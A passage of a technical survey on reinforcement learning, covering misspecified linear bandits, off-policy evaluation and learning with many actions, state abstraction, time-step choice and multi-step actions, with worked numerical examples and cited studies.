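Misspecification is the error that remains when the model fits as well as it can. For a linear model, it is the smallest number ε for which some set of weights predicts every option's mean reward to within ε. In the example with two identical descriptions, ε is 0.2.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, analyze a method that works in phases. The agent plays a small, informative set of options, fits the weights, drops every option whose predicted reward is clearly below the highest, and starts again with twice as many plays. With K options and T rounds, its regret is at most of order

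√(dT ln(KT)) + εT√d ln T

The first term accounts for regret from learning the weights, and the second for regret from misspecification. The second term grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Knowing ε in advance removes its ln T factor but not its T factor. The table shows both terms for 10,000 options, 25 features and an error of 0.01, without constants or logarithms. The last column gives the corresponding guarantee, √(KT), for an ordinary bandit method that ignores the features.

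| Rounds | Learning | Misspecification | Total with features | Without features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,050,000 | 1,000,000 |

Misspecification becomes the larger source of regret after 1/ε² rounds, or 10,000 here. After roughly K/(dε²) rounds, or four million, the agent has a better guarantee if it ignores the features and learns about each option separately. Features are therefore most useful early, when there is little data on each option.

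The factor √d arises because the agent predicts the rewards of untried options from those it has tried. Each prediction is a weighted sum of observed rewards. If each observation differs from the linear model by up to ε, the prediction can be off by as much as ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that the agent can choose its test options so that this sum is at most √d.

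For example, suppose an agent has tried 16 options described by 16 features, each option with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Another option has all 16 features equal to 1/4, so its predicted reward is a quarter of the sum of the 16 observed rewards. If each observed reward is 0.02 above its value under the linear model, the prediction is too high by 16 × 0.02 / 4 = 0.08, which is 0.02 × √16. If the new option's own reward is 0.02 below its value under the linear model, the total error is 0.10, or five times the misspecification.

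A cleverer method can't avoid this problem in general. Lattimore and colleagues, adapting an argument by Du and colleagues, use the fact that a space with many dimensions can contain a huge number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. With 1,000 features, a million options can each have such a direction. Suppose one option is worth 0.003 and all the others are worth 0. Whichever option it is, a linear model fits the rewards to within 0.001, so the features don't help identify it. Even without noise, the agent has to try about half a million options on average to find it, but an agent that accepts any option within about 0.09 of the best needs to try fewer than 8,000.

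In ordinary prediction, misspecification adds only about ε² to a model's average squared error, with no factor of d, if the error is measured on the same kind of data the model learned from. But a bandit agent picks the option with the highest prediction, and that prediction tends to be too high. A low average error on past data is therefore weak evidence that the features are good enough for making choices.

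The choice of method matters too. Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB, a standard method for linear bandits, can fail when the available options change. LinUCB picks the option with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the agent has only one option per round for a long time, and its features alternate between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). The true weights of 0.5 and −0.5 would give rewards of 0.005 and −0.005, but a misspecification of 0.01 reverses their signs, so the agent learns weights close to −0.5 and 0.5. Later it has to choose between an option with a reward of 0 and one with features (2, 1) and a reward of 0.5. It predicts −0.5 for the second option and never tries it. A larger bonus that allows for misspecification fixes this, but to set it the agent has to know ε, the maximum size of the misspecification.

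### When wrong predictions still lead to the right choice

An agent doesn't need accurate predictions if they still rank the best option first. Whether they do depends partly on the gap, the difference in mean reward between the best option and the next best. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, find that the critical level of misspecification is about gap/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Below that level, a suitable method's regret is very likely to stay under a fixed limit of order d²/gap, however long it runs. Above it, there are problems in which the features don't help, and every method loses about the gap per round until it has had time to try most of the options.

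DS-OFUL resembles LinUCB but updates its weights only when its uncertainty about the chosen option exceeds a cutoff. Once it is confident about an option, learning from more plays of it would add little information and keep distorting the weights with that option's misspecification. In a test with 100 options, 16 features and a misspecification of 0.02, the gap was about 0.18, so the critical level was 0.18/4 = 0.045. Over 10,000 rounds, DS-OFUL had an average regret of 236 with the cutoff at 0.05, compared with 405 for the version that learned from every round. With the cutoff at 0.13, it discarded too much data and its regret rose to 1,790.

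The critical level is only a rough guide. With the constants in the theorem, the guarantee for this test would require a misspecification below about 0.0001. In practice, features can also work when their misspecification is above the critical level. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in which the agent had to pick the cat from a pair of cat and dog images, each described by 512 features from a neural network. The gap was 1, so the critical level was about 0.044. SupLinUCB, which doesn't require the gap as an input, stopped accumulating regret even with a misspecification of 0.1. At 0.5, DS-OFUL did clearly worse than at the lower levels, whatever its cutoff.

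Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) show in *Bad Values but Good Behavior* that the misspecification can be larger than the gap. In their example, two options are worth 20 and 18, and their single feature is 3 and 1, so the model predicts 3θ for the first and θ for the second. The worst-case error is smallest at θ = 9.5, where the predictions are 28.5 and 9.5. Both are wrong by 8.5, although the gap is only 2. But least squares always gives a θ between 20/3 and 18, depending on how often the agent has tried each option. Since θ is positive, the model predicts a higher value for the first option, and the agent picks the better option every time.

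If the features stayed the same but the values were swapped, with 18 for the first option and 20 for the second, θ would still be positive and the agent would always prefer the worse option. The agent prefers the better option only if the errors happen to preserve the order of the values.

Banerjee and Gopalan call a set of values robust if the best option ranks first however the agent divides its plays among the options. This resembles strong dominance between categories, where no mixture of items can change which category ranks first. When the values are safely inside the robust region, LinUCB and a simple agent that explores at random in a shrinking share of rounds both have regret of order √T. To check for robustness exactly, one would fit the weights separately to each set of d options with independent features and see whether the best option always ranks first. With 100 options and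 16 features, there can be more than 10¹⁸ such sets, and the check also requires knowing the true values, so a designer can only approximate it.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) allows larger errors for worse options. Some set of weights must predict each option's value with an error of at most ρ times the gap between that value and the best value, where ρ is less than 1. If the best option is worth 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, the prediction can be off by 0.05 for an option worth 0.8 and by 0.4 for one worth 0.1. The prediction for the best option must be exact, and no other option's prediction can reach it. Liu and colleagues prove regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for LinUCB when ρ is at most of order 1/(d√(ln T)), and for a phased method when ρ is at most of order 1/√d.

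Under this condition, features need to separate the best options from the rest, but they can group poor options together. If the items worth 0.8 and 0.4 share their features and a third item is worth 1, predicting 0.7 for both satisfies the condition with ρ = 0.5. If the item worth 0.8 is the best, its prediction has to be exactly 0.8, and the other item gets the same prediction, so the condition fails for every ρ below 1.

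### Evaluating a new policy from past choices

Before changing a policy, a designer may want to estimate how well the new one would do, using only the log of past choices. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives each logged reward a weight equal to the new policy's probability of making that choice, divided by the old policy's probability:

estimated value = (1/n) × sum over the log of [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × r

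Here n is the number of records, x is the situation, a is the chosen option and r is its reward, while π and π₀ are the new and old policies. If the new policy would choose an option four times as often as the old one did, each reward from that option counts four times. The estimate is right on average as long as the old policy had some chance of making every choice the new one might make. Otherwise, the options the old policy could never choose count as if their rewards were zero.

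With many options, the weights can become very large. Suppose the old policy chose at random among K options and the new one always picks a single option that succeeds half the time. Records of that option get a weight of K, and all others get 0. With 10,000 records and 10 options, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.02. With 5,000 options, only about two of the records are of the chosen option, and the standard error is 0.5, too large for the estimate to be useful. In experiments, Saito and Joachims (2022, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*) found that the variance of IPS grew more than 300-fold as the number of options rose from 10 to 5,000.

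### Weighting by description instead of by option

Saito and Joachims propose a remedy called marginalized IPS, or MIPS, which describes each option by one or more features. This description is called an embedding. The weight is now the new policy's probability of choosing an option with that description, divided by the old policy's probability of doing so. Rewards from all the options that share a description then contribute to the estimate.

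In one example, an old policy chooses three options with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and a new one chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) can't account for the first option, because the old policy never chooses it, and gives the second a weight of 4. Each option can appear with any of three descriptions, in different proportions. Weighting by description instead reduces the largest weight to 1.5, and the log covers every description the new policy would produce.

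The estimate is right on average if the old policy could also produce every description the new one would, and if the options have no direct effect. The second condition means that, once the situation and the description are known, the choice of option makes no further difference to the reward. For movies described by genre, any two comedies would have to be equally rewarding for a given viewer, which corresponds to the earlier condition that all the items in a category have the same mean reward.

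A coarse description lowers the variance but can introduce bias. Suppose there are 1,000 options in 10 genres of 100, and half the options in each genre succeed 80% of the time and the other half 40%. The old policy chose at random. The new policy always picks one particular option that succeeds 80% of the time, so its true value is 0.8. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of three estimates. The third uses a finer description that records both the genre and whether the option is in the better half.

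| Records | Each option separately (IPS) | Genre only | Genre and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The genre estimate soon settles at 0.6, the average for the genre, and its error stays at 0.2. It is more accurate than IPS only with fewer than about 20,000 records. A policy that always picked one of the worse options is worth only 0.4, but its estimate would also be 0.6, so an evaluator who used genres alone could not tell the two policies apart.

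In Saito and Joachims's formula, the bias is small if the description nearly determines the option, if options with the same description have similar rewards, or if the new policy chooses within each description much as the old one did. For example, genres would work well for comparing policies that differ only in how often they recommend comedies. Saito and Joachims also suggest leaving out some features on purpose when data is scarce, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias.

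*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (Saito, Ren and Joachims, 2023) keeps the coarse weights but corrects for differences within each group. Its estimator, OffCEM, uses a model f to predict each option's reward. It applies the weights only to the part of the logged reward that f did not predict, then adds the reward f predicts for the new policy. The estimate is right on average if f gets the differences between options in the same group right, even if f's predictions are too high or too low overall.

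In the example, suppose f predicts 0.4 for the better options and 0 for the worse ones, so both predictions are too low by 0.4. The logged rewards average 0.6 and the predictions for them average 0.2, a difference of 0.4. Adding this difference to the 0.4 that f predicts for the new policy gives the correct value of 0.8. If f predicted a difference of only 0.2 between the better and worse options, the estimate would be 0.7, which would still halve the bias.

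### Learned embeddings and clustered contexts

Ready-made descriptions of options, such as genres, may not suit the evaluation. Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, train a neural network to produce the embedding from the log. Their embedding depends on the situation as well as the option, because the same option can have very different effects in different situations. In their example, a dose of adrenaline can save one patient and kill another.

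Training minimizes the sum of three terms. The first is the error in predicting rewards from the embedding. The second is smaller when the embedding identifies the option precisely, which limits bias. The third is smaller when the embedding leaves the option uncertain, which is meant to limit variance. The argument for the third term is fairly weak because it relies on an upper bound on the variance of MIPS that is higher than the variance of IPS, and Saito and Joachims had already proved that MIPS never has higher variance than IPS.

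Chandak and colleagues first tested the method, CAEL-MIPS, on simulated data with 500 options, 1,000 records and 30 runs. It had a lower mean squared error than IPS, a reward model on its own, and an earlier method that learned embeddings only by predicting rewards. The earlier method used a linear reward model, and the researchers chose nonlinear simulated rewards, so this comparison favored the new method. They also tested CAEL-MIPS on real data from a Japanese fashion site with 240 options, where the reward was a click. In each of 30 runs, they used 10,000 records of random recommendations to estimate the value of a Thompson sampling policy. CAEL-MIPS was more accurate than IPS in over 75% of the runs, and in about 40% its squared error was less than a tenth of IPS's.

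*Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Guzmán-Olivares, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) groups situations instead of options. Its estimator, CHIPS, compares how often the two policies choose each option within a cluster of similar situations. If the old policy never showed an article to one reader, the log may still contain rewards from similar readers who saw it. In tests on simulated data and a real recommendation dataset, clustering improved accuracy, especially when the log had little information on some combinations of situation and option.

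CHIPS assumes that an option has the same expected reward in every situation within a cluster. When this is false, the estimate can miss the benefit of personalization. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of two kinds of reader. Each kind gives a reward of 0.8 for its preferred article and 0.4 for the other, and the old policy chose between the two articles at random. A new policy that always gives readers their preferred article is worth 0.8. But across the cluster it shows each article half the time, as the old policy did, so CHIPS estimates its value at 0.6. Like the linear model without interaction terms, CHIPS doesn't account for the match between reader and article within a cluster.

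### Finding a good policy among many options

Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, argue that when a policy is learned from a log with many options, searching for the policy with the highest estimated value is a bigger problem than estimating that value accurately, so the most accurate estimator may not lead to the best policy.

A softmax policy gives each option a score and converts the scores into choice probabilities. Training adjusts the scores step by step to increase the policy's estimated value. With the IPS family of estimators, training can stay on a plateau, with almost no improvement, for a number of steps proportional to the number of options. There can also be exponentially many local maxima, where every small change makes the estimate worse although a much better policy exists elsewhere. MIPS doesn't avoid these problems, because training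 still has to adjust a score for every option to change the probability of a group. MIPS also can't help choose within a group, since moving probability from one member to another leaves the estimate unchanged.

One remedy is to give the policy fewer choices to learn. A method called POTEC uses a reward model to pick the best option in each group and learns only which group to choose. With unlimited data it aims for the same policy as OffCEM, but it did consistently better in Aouali and Sakhi's experiments. They attribute the difference entirely to easier optimization, but learning fewer choices also leaves less room for overfitting, which may explain part of it.

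The remedy they favor replaces the estimated value with a weighted log-likelihood:

(1/n) × sum over the log of g × ln π(a | x)

The policy learns to imitate logged choices, giving more weight to those that earned high rewards. If the scores are linear in the trainable parameters, every local maximum of this objective is also a global maximum. This guarantee doesn't hold when training a whole neural network, but the updates are still better behaved than with inverse propensity scoring (IPS).

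Aouali and Sakhi compared weighted log-likelihood methods with IPS methods on recommendation data from MovieLens (about 60,000 options), Twitch (about 200,000) and GoodReads (about a million). The weighted log-likelihood methods produced better policies on all three datasets and were much less sensitive to the learning rate schedule and batch size, but they were very poor at estimating a policy's value. Among the IPS methods too, a less accurate estimator sometimes led to a better policy.

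If g is the reward, the learned probabilities are proportional to an option's mean reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. Suppose one option has a mean reward of 0.8 and the old policy chose it 1% of the time, while another has a mean reward of 0.4 and was chosen 10% of the time. The first option would get only a fifth of the second's probability. Dividing the reward by the old policy's probability of choosing the option corrects this. Aouali and Sakhi set a lower limit on that probability so that a few rare choices can't dominate the result. Neither approach can learn much about good options that the old policy almost never tried.

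### A procedure for choosing features

1. Look for options with the same or nearly the same features and compare their real values, using outcomes the designer cares about as well as rewards. Start with the options that might be best, because a shared description does the most harm there. Add a feature wherever the differences are too large to ignore.

2. Take two options and write out the difference between their predicted rewards. If no feature of the situation remains in it, the model will rank them the same way everywhere. Add interaction terms, or give each option its own weights if there is enough data.

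3. Collect some data from randomly chosen options, fit the model, and check its errors option by option. Compare the largest with gap/√d, after allowing for noise. Errors far below that level are reassuring, while larger ones call for the next test.

4. Refit the model several times, giving more weight to different options each time. If the top choice changes, it depends on what the agent happened to try. If it stays the same, compare it with the option that has the best average in the random data, because a model can be consistently wrong.

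5. Estimate how long the agent will run. If it will run for anything like K/(dε²) rounds, give frequently used options a feature of their own, so that their own results can correct the shared prediction.

6. Record the probability of every choice. Evaluate each new policy with both coarse and fine descriptions, and treat a difference larger than sampling noise as a sign that the coarse one leaves out something important. Use fine descriptions or a correction like OffCEM's whenever the new policy changes which members of a group it chooses.

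7. With thousands of options or more, choose a training objective that is easy to optimize, and judge the resulting policy separately. Use records that played no part in the training, followed by a small randomized trial that measures real value directly.

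## Grouping states and choosing action length in sequential tasks

A choice in a sequential task affects later decisions, unlike a choice in a bandit, which earns its reward at once and doesn't affect later rounds. For example, a robot's first movement determines where it is when it makes the second. The designer then has to decide how finely to divide the situations and how much time to leave between decisions, as well as how finely to divide the actions.

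### Markov decision processes and Q-values

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a) between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ. A reward k steps from now counts γᵏ times as much as one now, so no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

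The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × max Q\*(s′, a′)

In an MDP, Q-learning moves the agent's estimate for the action it took toward the reward plus the discount factor γ times its highest estimate for any action a′ available in the next state. An error in one state's estimates can therefore spread to the states that lead to it.

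A state is Markov if it holds everything relevant to predicting what comes next. When an agent treats several states as one, the combined state usually lacks this property, because the outcome of an action can depend on which of the original states the agent is in.

### Five kinds of state grouping

State abstraction means treating several states as one. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the many existing proposals into five classes, according to what the states in a group must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes what each class guarantees. In the table, planning means calculating a policy from a known model of the grouped task. Groups can get larger further down the table because their states need less in common.

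| What grouped states share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Q-values under every policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Q-values under the best policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| The best action and its value | Finds the best policy | Ranks the best action first, but estimates may never settle |
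| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the classes with an agent on a grid that also has a color setting and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can change either one for a penalty, but doing so never helps. The penalty for changing the counter is always 1, so the counter affects no Q-value and the agent can ignore it. The penalty for changing the color is larger at higher settings, so a grouping that keeps all Q-values has to record the color, even though changing it is never the best action. With d = 100, the full task has 10,000 states for each grid position. Keeping all Q-values reduces this to 100, and keeping only the best action and its value reduces it to one. Keeping only the best action, without its value, also removes one of the two position coordinates, and planning then produces a worse policy.

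The designer usually has to solve a task before knowing which of its states have the same Q-values. Walsh and colleagues justify this work by reusing what they learn from it. They solve several small tasks, find out which variables matter in them, and ignore the rest in larger tasks of the same kind.

### When the best action is the same but its value is not

If the same action is best in every state, an agent that knows this action loses nothing by treating the states alike. The problem in the last row of the table is learning which action it is. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) shows this with a corridor whose states look identical to the agent. A version with four rooms is small enough to work out by hand.

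The agent starts in a lobby, where it can quit for a reward of −1 or enter the first room for 0. In the first three rooms, going forward gives a reward of −1 and leads to the next room. In the fourth, it ends the task with a reward of 3. Going back always gives a reward of −1, and from the first room it leads to the lobby. There is no discounting. The best policy is to enter and keep going forward, for a total of −1 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 0. Going forward is the best action in every room, but its value is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the four rooms, respectively.

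The agent can't tell the rooms apart, so it keeps one estimate for going forward and one for going back. If w is the share of its forward moves that it makes in the last room, the forward estimate settles where

Q(forward) = w × 3 + (1 − w) × (−1 + the higher of the two corridor estimates)

Suppose the agent explores by tossing a coin at every step. It often turns back before reaching the end, so only one forward move in ten happens in the last room. The estimates settle at −3.75 for going forward and −3.5 for going back. By these estimates, the agent should turn back if it is ever in the corridor, and should quit for −1 rather than enter. Each move from one room to the next brings it closer to the reward of 3, but both rooms have the same estimate, so the move seems to bring only a loss.

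Eberhard and colleagues' remedy, Committed Q-learning, changes only how the agent explores. The agent chooses an action when it enters a group of states and repeats it until it moves to another group. An agent that commits to going forward passes through each room once, so w is 1/4 and the estimate for going forward settles at 0. The estimate for going back settles at −1, and the agent correctly prefers to enter and go forward. In simulations with corridors of several lengths, each repeated 1,000 times, Committed Q-learning quickly found the best policy, while ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors.

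The value of 0 is the value of the first room, where the agent enters. The average over all four rooms, 1.5, would be a worse guide. If quitting gave a reward of 1, an agent using the average would enter the corridor and end up with 0.

Commitment doesn't help when entrances to the same group lead to states with very different values. Suppose one door leads to a state worth 1 and another to a state worth −1, the two states look the same, and the agent can decline either door and receive 0. It should use only the first door, but a single value for the group makes both doors look equally good. Eberhard and colleagues call a task rewire-robust if any policy that looks best after rearranging which entrances lead where is also best in the original task. They prove that in every such task, Committed Q-learning finds the best policy among those that depend only on the current group. The two-door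 task isn't rewire-robust, so the designer has to split the group or let the agent remember which door it used.

Learning a model of the grouped task raises a similar problem. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that guarantees existed for learning a model and for state abstraction separately, but not for combining them.

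### How much an approximate grouping can lose

Few real states have exactly equal Q-values. Abel and colleagues therefore allow states into the same group if, for every action, their Q-values differ by at most ε. They prove that the best policy for the grouped task, when used in the original one, loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state. The proof explains the two factors of 1/(1 − γ). Errors of up to ε build up over future steps, so the grouped Q-values can be wrong by ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate one action by this amount and underrate another, and so choose an action that is worse by 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make such a mistake at every step, which adds the second factor.

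The bound depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. The table uses ε = 0.001.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Largest loss under the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the last row the bound exceeds the highest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. The same is true whenever ε is at least (1 − γ)/2. To limit the loss to a tenth of the highest possible value at γ = 0.99, the Q-values in a group would have to agree to within 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 100.

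The bound holds for any fixed weighting of the states within a group, because the states are nearly alike, so the choice of weights makes little difference. But the bound applies to planning with those weights, and doesn't show that Q-learning will find the policy.

A designer can group states by similar rewards and transition probabilities without solving the task, but the bound is then much weaker. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² becomes [1 + γ(N − 1)]/(1 − γ)³, where N is the number of original states. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000006. These bounds describe the worst case, and Abel and colleagues report that approximate groupings simplified a range of simulated tasks with a limited loss in performance.

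### Grouping actions, and states together with actions

Grouping actions is safer than grouping states in one respect. If the agent still sees the true state and a fixed rule picks the action within each category, the grouped task is itself an MDP, because each category has definite rewards and transition probabilities in each state. Q-learning then works as usual, though the agent can still miss a good action inside a poor category, as it can in a bandit.

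Actions belong in the same category only if they lead to equally good futures. Two doors may both give no immediate reward, while one leads to a room worth 10 and the other to a dead end. If every state has a category whose average Q-value is within δ of the best action's, the best policy over categories loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 100.

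Sometimes state-action pairs are equivalent even though the states and actions are not equivalent separately. Suppose a robot faces either a wall with a door on its left or the mirror image, with a door on its right. The best action differs, so the robot can't merge the two states and keep its usual actions. But turning left in the first state and turning right in the second have equivalent results, so both can become "turn toward the door". A mapping of this kind that preserves rewards and transitions is called an MDP homomorphism. Ravindran's *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2004) develops a general theory of such mappings, including how to reduce an MDP to a smaller equivalent one. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) drops the requirement that the smaller task be an MDP, which can make it much smaller still.

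### Why actions look alike at short time steps

A robot's controller might choose a new action ten or fifty times a second. Choosing more often lets it react sooner and should never lower the best achievable reward, because a controller that can change its action every 0.02 seconds can also hold it for 0.1 seconds. But shorter steps can make it much harder to learn how to achieve that reward.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that as the time step h shrinks, the Q-values of all the actions in a state converge to the value of that state. An action that lasts h seconds earns reward for only h seconds and moves the system only a distance proportional to h. Afterwards, the agent follows its usual policy whichever action it took. If the state's value changes smoothly, the Q-values of two actions therefore differ by at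 most an amount roughly proportional to h.

Suppose the right steering action earns 1 more unit of reward per second than the wrong one for as long as the agent holds it. The difference between their Q-values is then 0.1 at ten decisions a second and 0.02 at fifty. Suppose also that the agent judges each action by the total reward that follows, which has a standard deviation of 1 at either speed. The number of samples needed to tell two averages apart grows as one over the square of their difference, so the agent needs on the order of 100 samples per action at ten decisions a second and 2,500 at fifty. Halving the time between decisions halves the difference in Q-values and requires about four times as many samples. The agent also collects samples twice as fast, so the time needed only about doubles. This estimate is rough because successive totals share much of their noise.

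The factor of four assumes that the noise stays the same. If the agent learns from the change over a single step, and the variance of that change is proportional to h, halving the step only doubles the number of samples needed.

Finer timing can thus make differences in value too small to detect, even though every action has its own estimate. If a neural network's estimates are wrong by 0.05, the agent can still rank two actions that differ by 0.2 but not two that differ by 0.02.

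### Learning the advantage per second

One remedy dates from a 1994 paper by Baird. The agent splits each Q-value into two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + h × A(s, a)

Here V(s) is the value of the state, and A(s, a) is the action's advantage per second, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do, divided by the length of the step. In the steering example, the difference in A is 1 at every speed. Tallec and colleagues' method, Deep Advantage Updating, trains neural networks to estimate V and A. It also sets the advantage of the agent's preferred action to zero, because otherwise the agent could move any amount from one part to the other without changing Q.

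Other settings have to change with the time step too. With γ = 0.99 per step, an agent looks about 100 steps ahead, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second but only two at fifty. Keeping a ten-second horizon at fifty decisions a second requires γ ≈ 0.998. Random exploration also covers less distance when steps are shorter. If an agent chooses left or right at random ten times in one second, it typically ends up about 32% as far from its starting point as if it had kept going one way. If it chooses a hundred times in that second, it gets only 10% as far. Tallec and colleagues therefore use random noise that changes gradually, so that the agent keeps trying one direction for a while.

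They compared Deep Advantage Updating with DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks. It performed reasonably at all the time steps on three of them (a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant). DDPG got worse at short time steps on two tasks and more erratic on another. Noise hid any difference on a fourth task, and on the fifth, a running cheetah, the results of Deep Advantage Updating also varied with the time step.

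Dividing by h enlarges the noise along with the gap, so it can't replace missing data. It mainly helps the network, which no longer has to represent tiny differences between actions alongside large differences between states.

Two later papers support this diagnosis. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the smallest difference between any two actions in a state. This difference shrinks in proportion to h unless the agent rescales it. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) also uses the advantage per second to keep the actions distinct.

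In *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the two parts with a single estimate whose differences between actions don't shrink as the time step gets shorter. Assuming a fixed set of recorded transitions, they find that a shorter step approximates the continuous task more closely but can increase the statistical error, so it may not produce a better policy.

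A simpler problem shows the same trade-off. Suppose we estimate how fast a jittery quantity drifts from n pairs of readings, with the two readings in each pair separated by a time step h. In suitable units, the error from the step length is h and the random error is 1/√(nh). Their sum is smallest at h ≈ 0.06 for 1,000 pairs and h ≈ 0.03 for 8,000. The best step length therefore halves when there is eight times as much data, as does the best spacing of options on a line.

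### Actions that last several steps

The agent can also keep the short time step and add actions that last longer, such as "walk to the door". Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the usual framework for such actions in 1999 and called them "options". They are called multi-step actions here, because "option" in this report means anything the agent can choose. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) defines a multi-step action as a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state.

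If a multi-step action lasts K steps and earns a discounted total of R on the way, the agent moves its Q-value toward

R + γᴷ × (highest Q-value in the state where it stops)

One update can therefore carry information about a reward back K steps. Multi-step actions also increase the difference between choices. In the steering example at fifty decisions a second, holding each action for ten steps raises this difference from 0.02 to about 0.2, so the agent needs about a hundredth as many samples per comparison. But it can't react to new information during those ten steps unless the designer lets it stop early. Guarantees are also scarcer for multi-step actions than for grouped states. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* reports no such bounds for multi-step actions and describes their existence as doubtful.

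Kotamreddy and Machado tested multi-step actions on simulated floors with four or nine rooms, where the only reward was 1 for reaching a goal. They used eigenoptions, which lead the agent between parts of the environment that are many steps apart. The agent, or the researcher if the layout is known, computes these destinations from how often each state follows every other state.

Agents had 6 ready-made eigenoptions for four rooms and 24 for nine. In nearly all layouts, agents that learned a Q-value for each eigenoption reached the goal faster than agents that used eigenoptions only to explore. A further test separated learning from exploration by having agents move one step at a time while updating the Q-values of any multi-step action that would have made the same move. They could use the multi-step actions only when evaluated after each episode. Agents with eigenoptions learned useful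 values faster at first than agents with actions leading to doorways, but sometimes kept to inefficient routes for longer.

The results were less reliable when the agent had to discover the eigenoptions while learning the task. Learning their Q-values still helped in the four-room environment. In the nine-room environment, the median result improved, but a few runs went much worse. In one of those runs, the agent got close to the goal but began to favor another multi-step action before it had taken enough random single steps to reach the goal. A wrong value estimate does more harm for a long action than for a single step because it can change where the agent spends most of its time. With images as input and ready-made eigenoptions, learning their values helped slightly in the nine-room environment and not at all in the four-room one.

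### Discovered actions in ten Atari games

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, obtained better results with an agent called Wayfarer, on ten games that researchers had selected for their slow progress. Three neural networks learn at the same time:

1. One network finds features of the screen that change slowly and relate to what the agent can control, such as which part of the map its character is in.
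2. Another learns two multi-step actions for each feature, one that increases it and one that decreases it. The game score plays no part in this.
3. The main network learns from the score to choose among ordinary joystick actions and the multi-step ones.

Scores were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. After 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score across the games was 2.51 times that of a version without multi-step actions, and its mean score was 1.21 times as high. The gap between these ratios shows that the benefit was uneven across games, and each game had only three runs.

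In the longer main experiment, which ran for 200 million frames, Wayfarer had a median score of 0.69. It beat two established agents that also learn from a single game at a time, and it matched DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plays several copies at once. No agent got a positive score in *Pitfall!*. Wayfarer had discovered actions that crossed pits and other hazards there, but it had not learned which of its skills led to a positive score.

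Long actions greatly reduce the number of decisions some tasks require. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, reaching the first key takes about 70 joystick decisions but a handful of multi-step actions. In *Private Eye*, a single discovered action reached an important item that would otherwise take about 600 correct decisions to reach.

Lintunen and Machado attribute the gains partly to faster credit assignment, but the evidence for this is weaker than for exploration. A version that used multi-step actions only to explore did worse overall but was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore. That version also explored by a different rule, and when both versions used the same rule, learning values for the multi-step actions helped only slightly.

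Wayfarer may have avoided the worst failures of the room experiments because it relies on long actions less as it learns. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it used them heavily when it first reached a room and shifted to joystick actions as the room became familiar. While a long action runs, the main network also learns about each joystick move after the first, so it can later make a useful journey without the long action and adjust its route along the way.

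### Zooming in on a precise action

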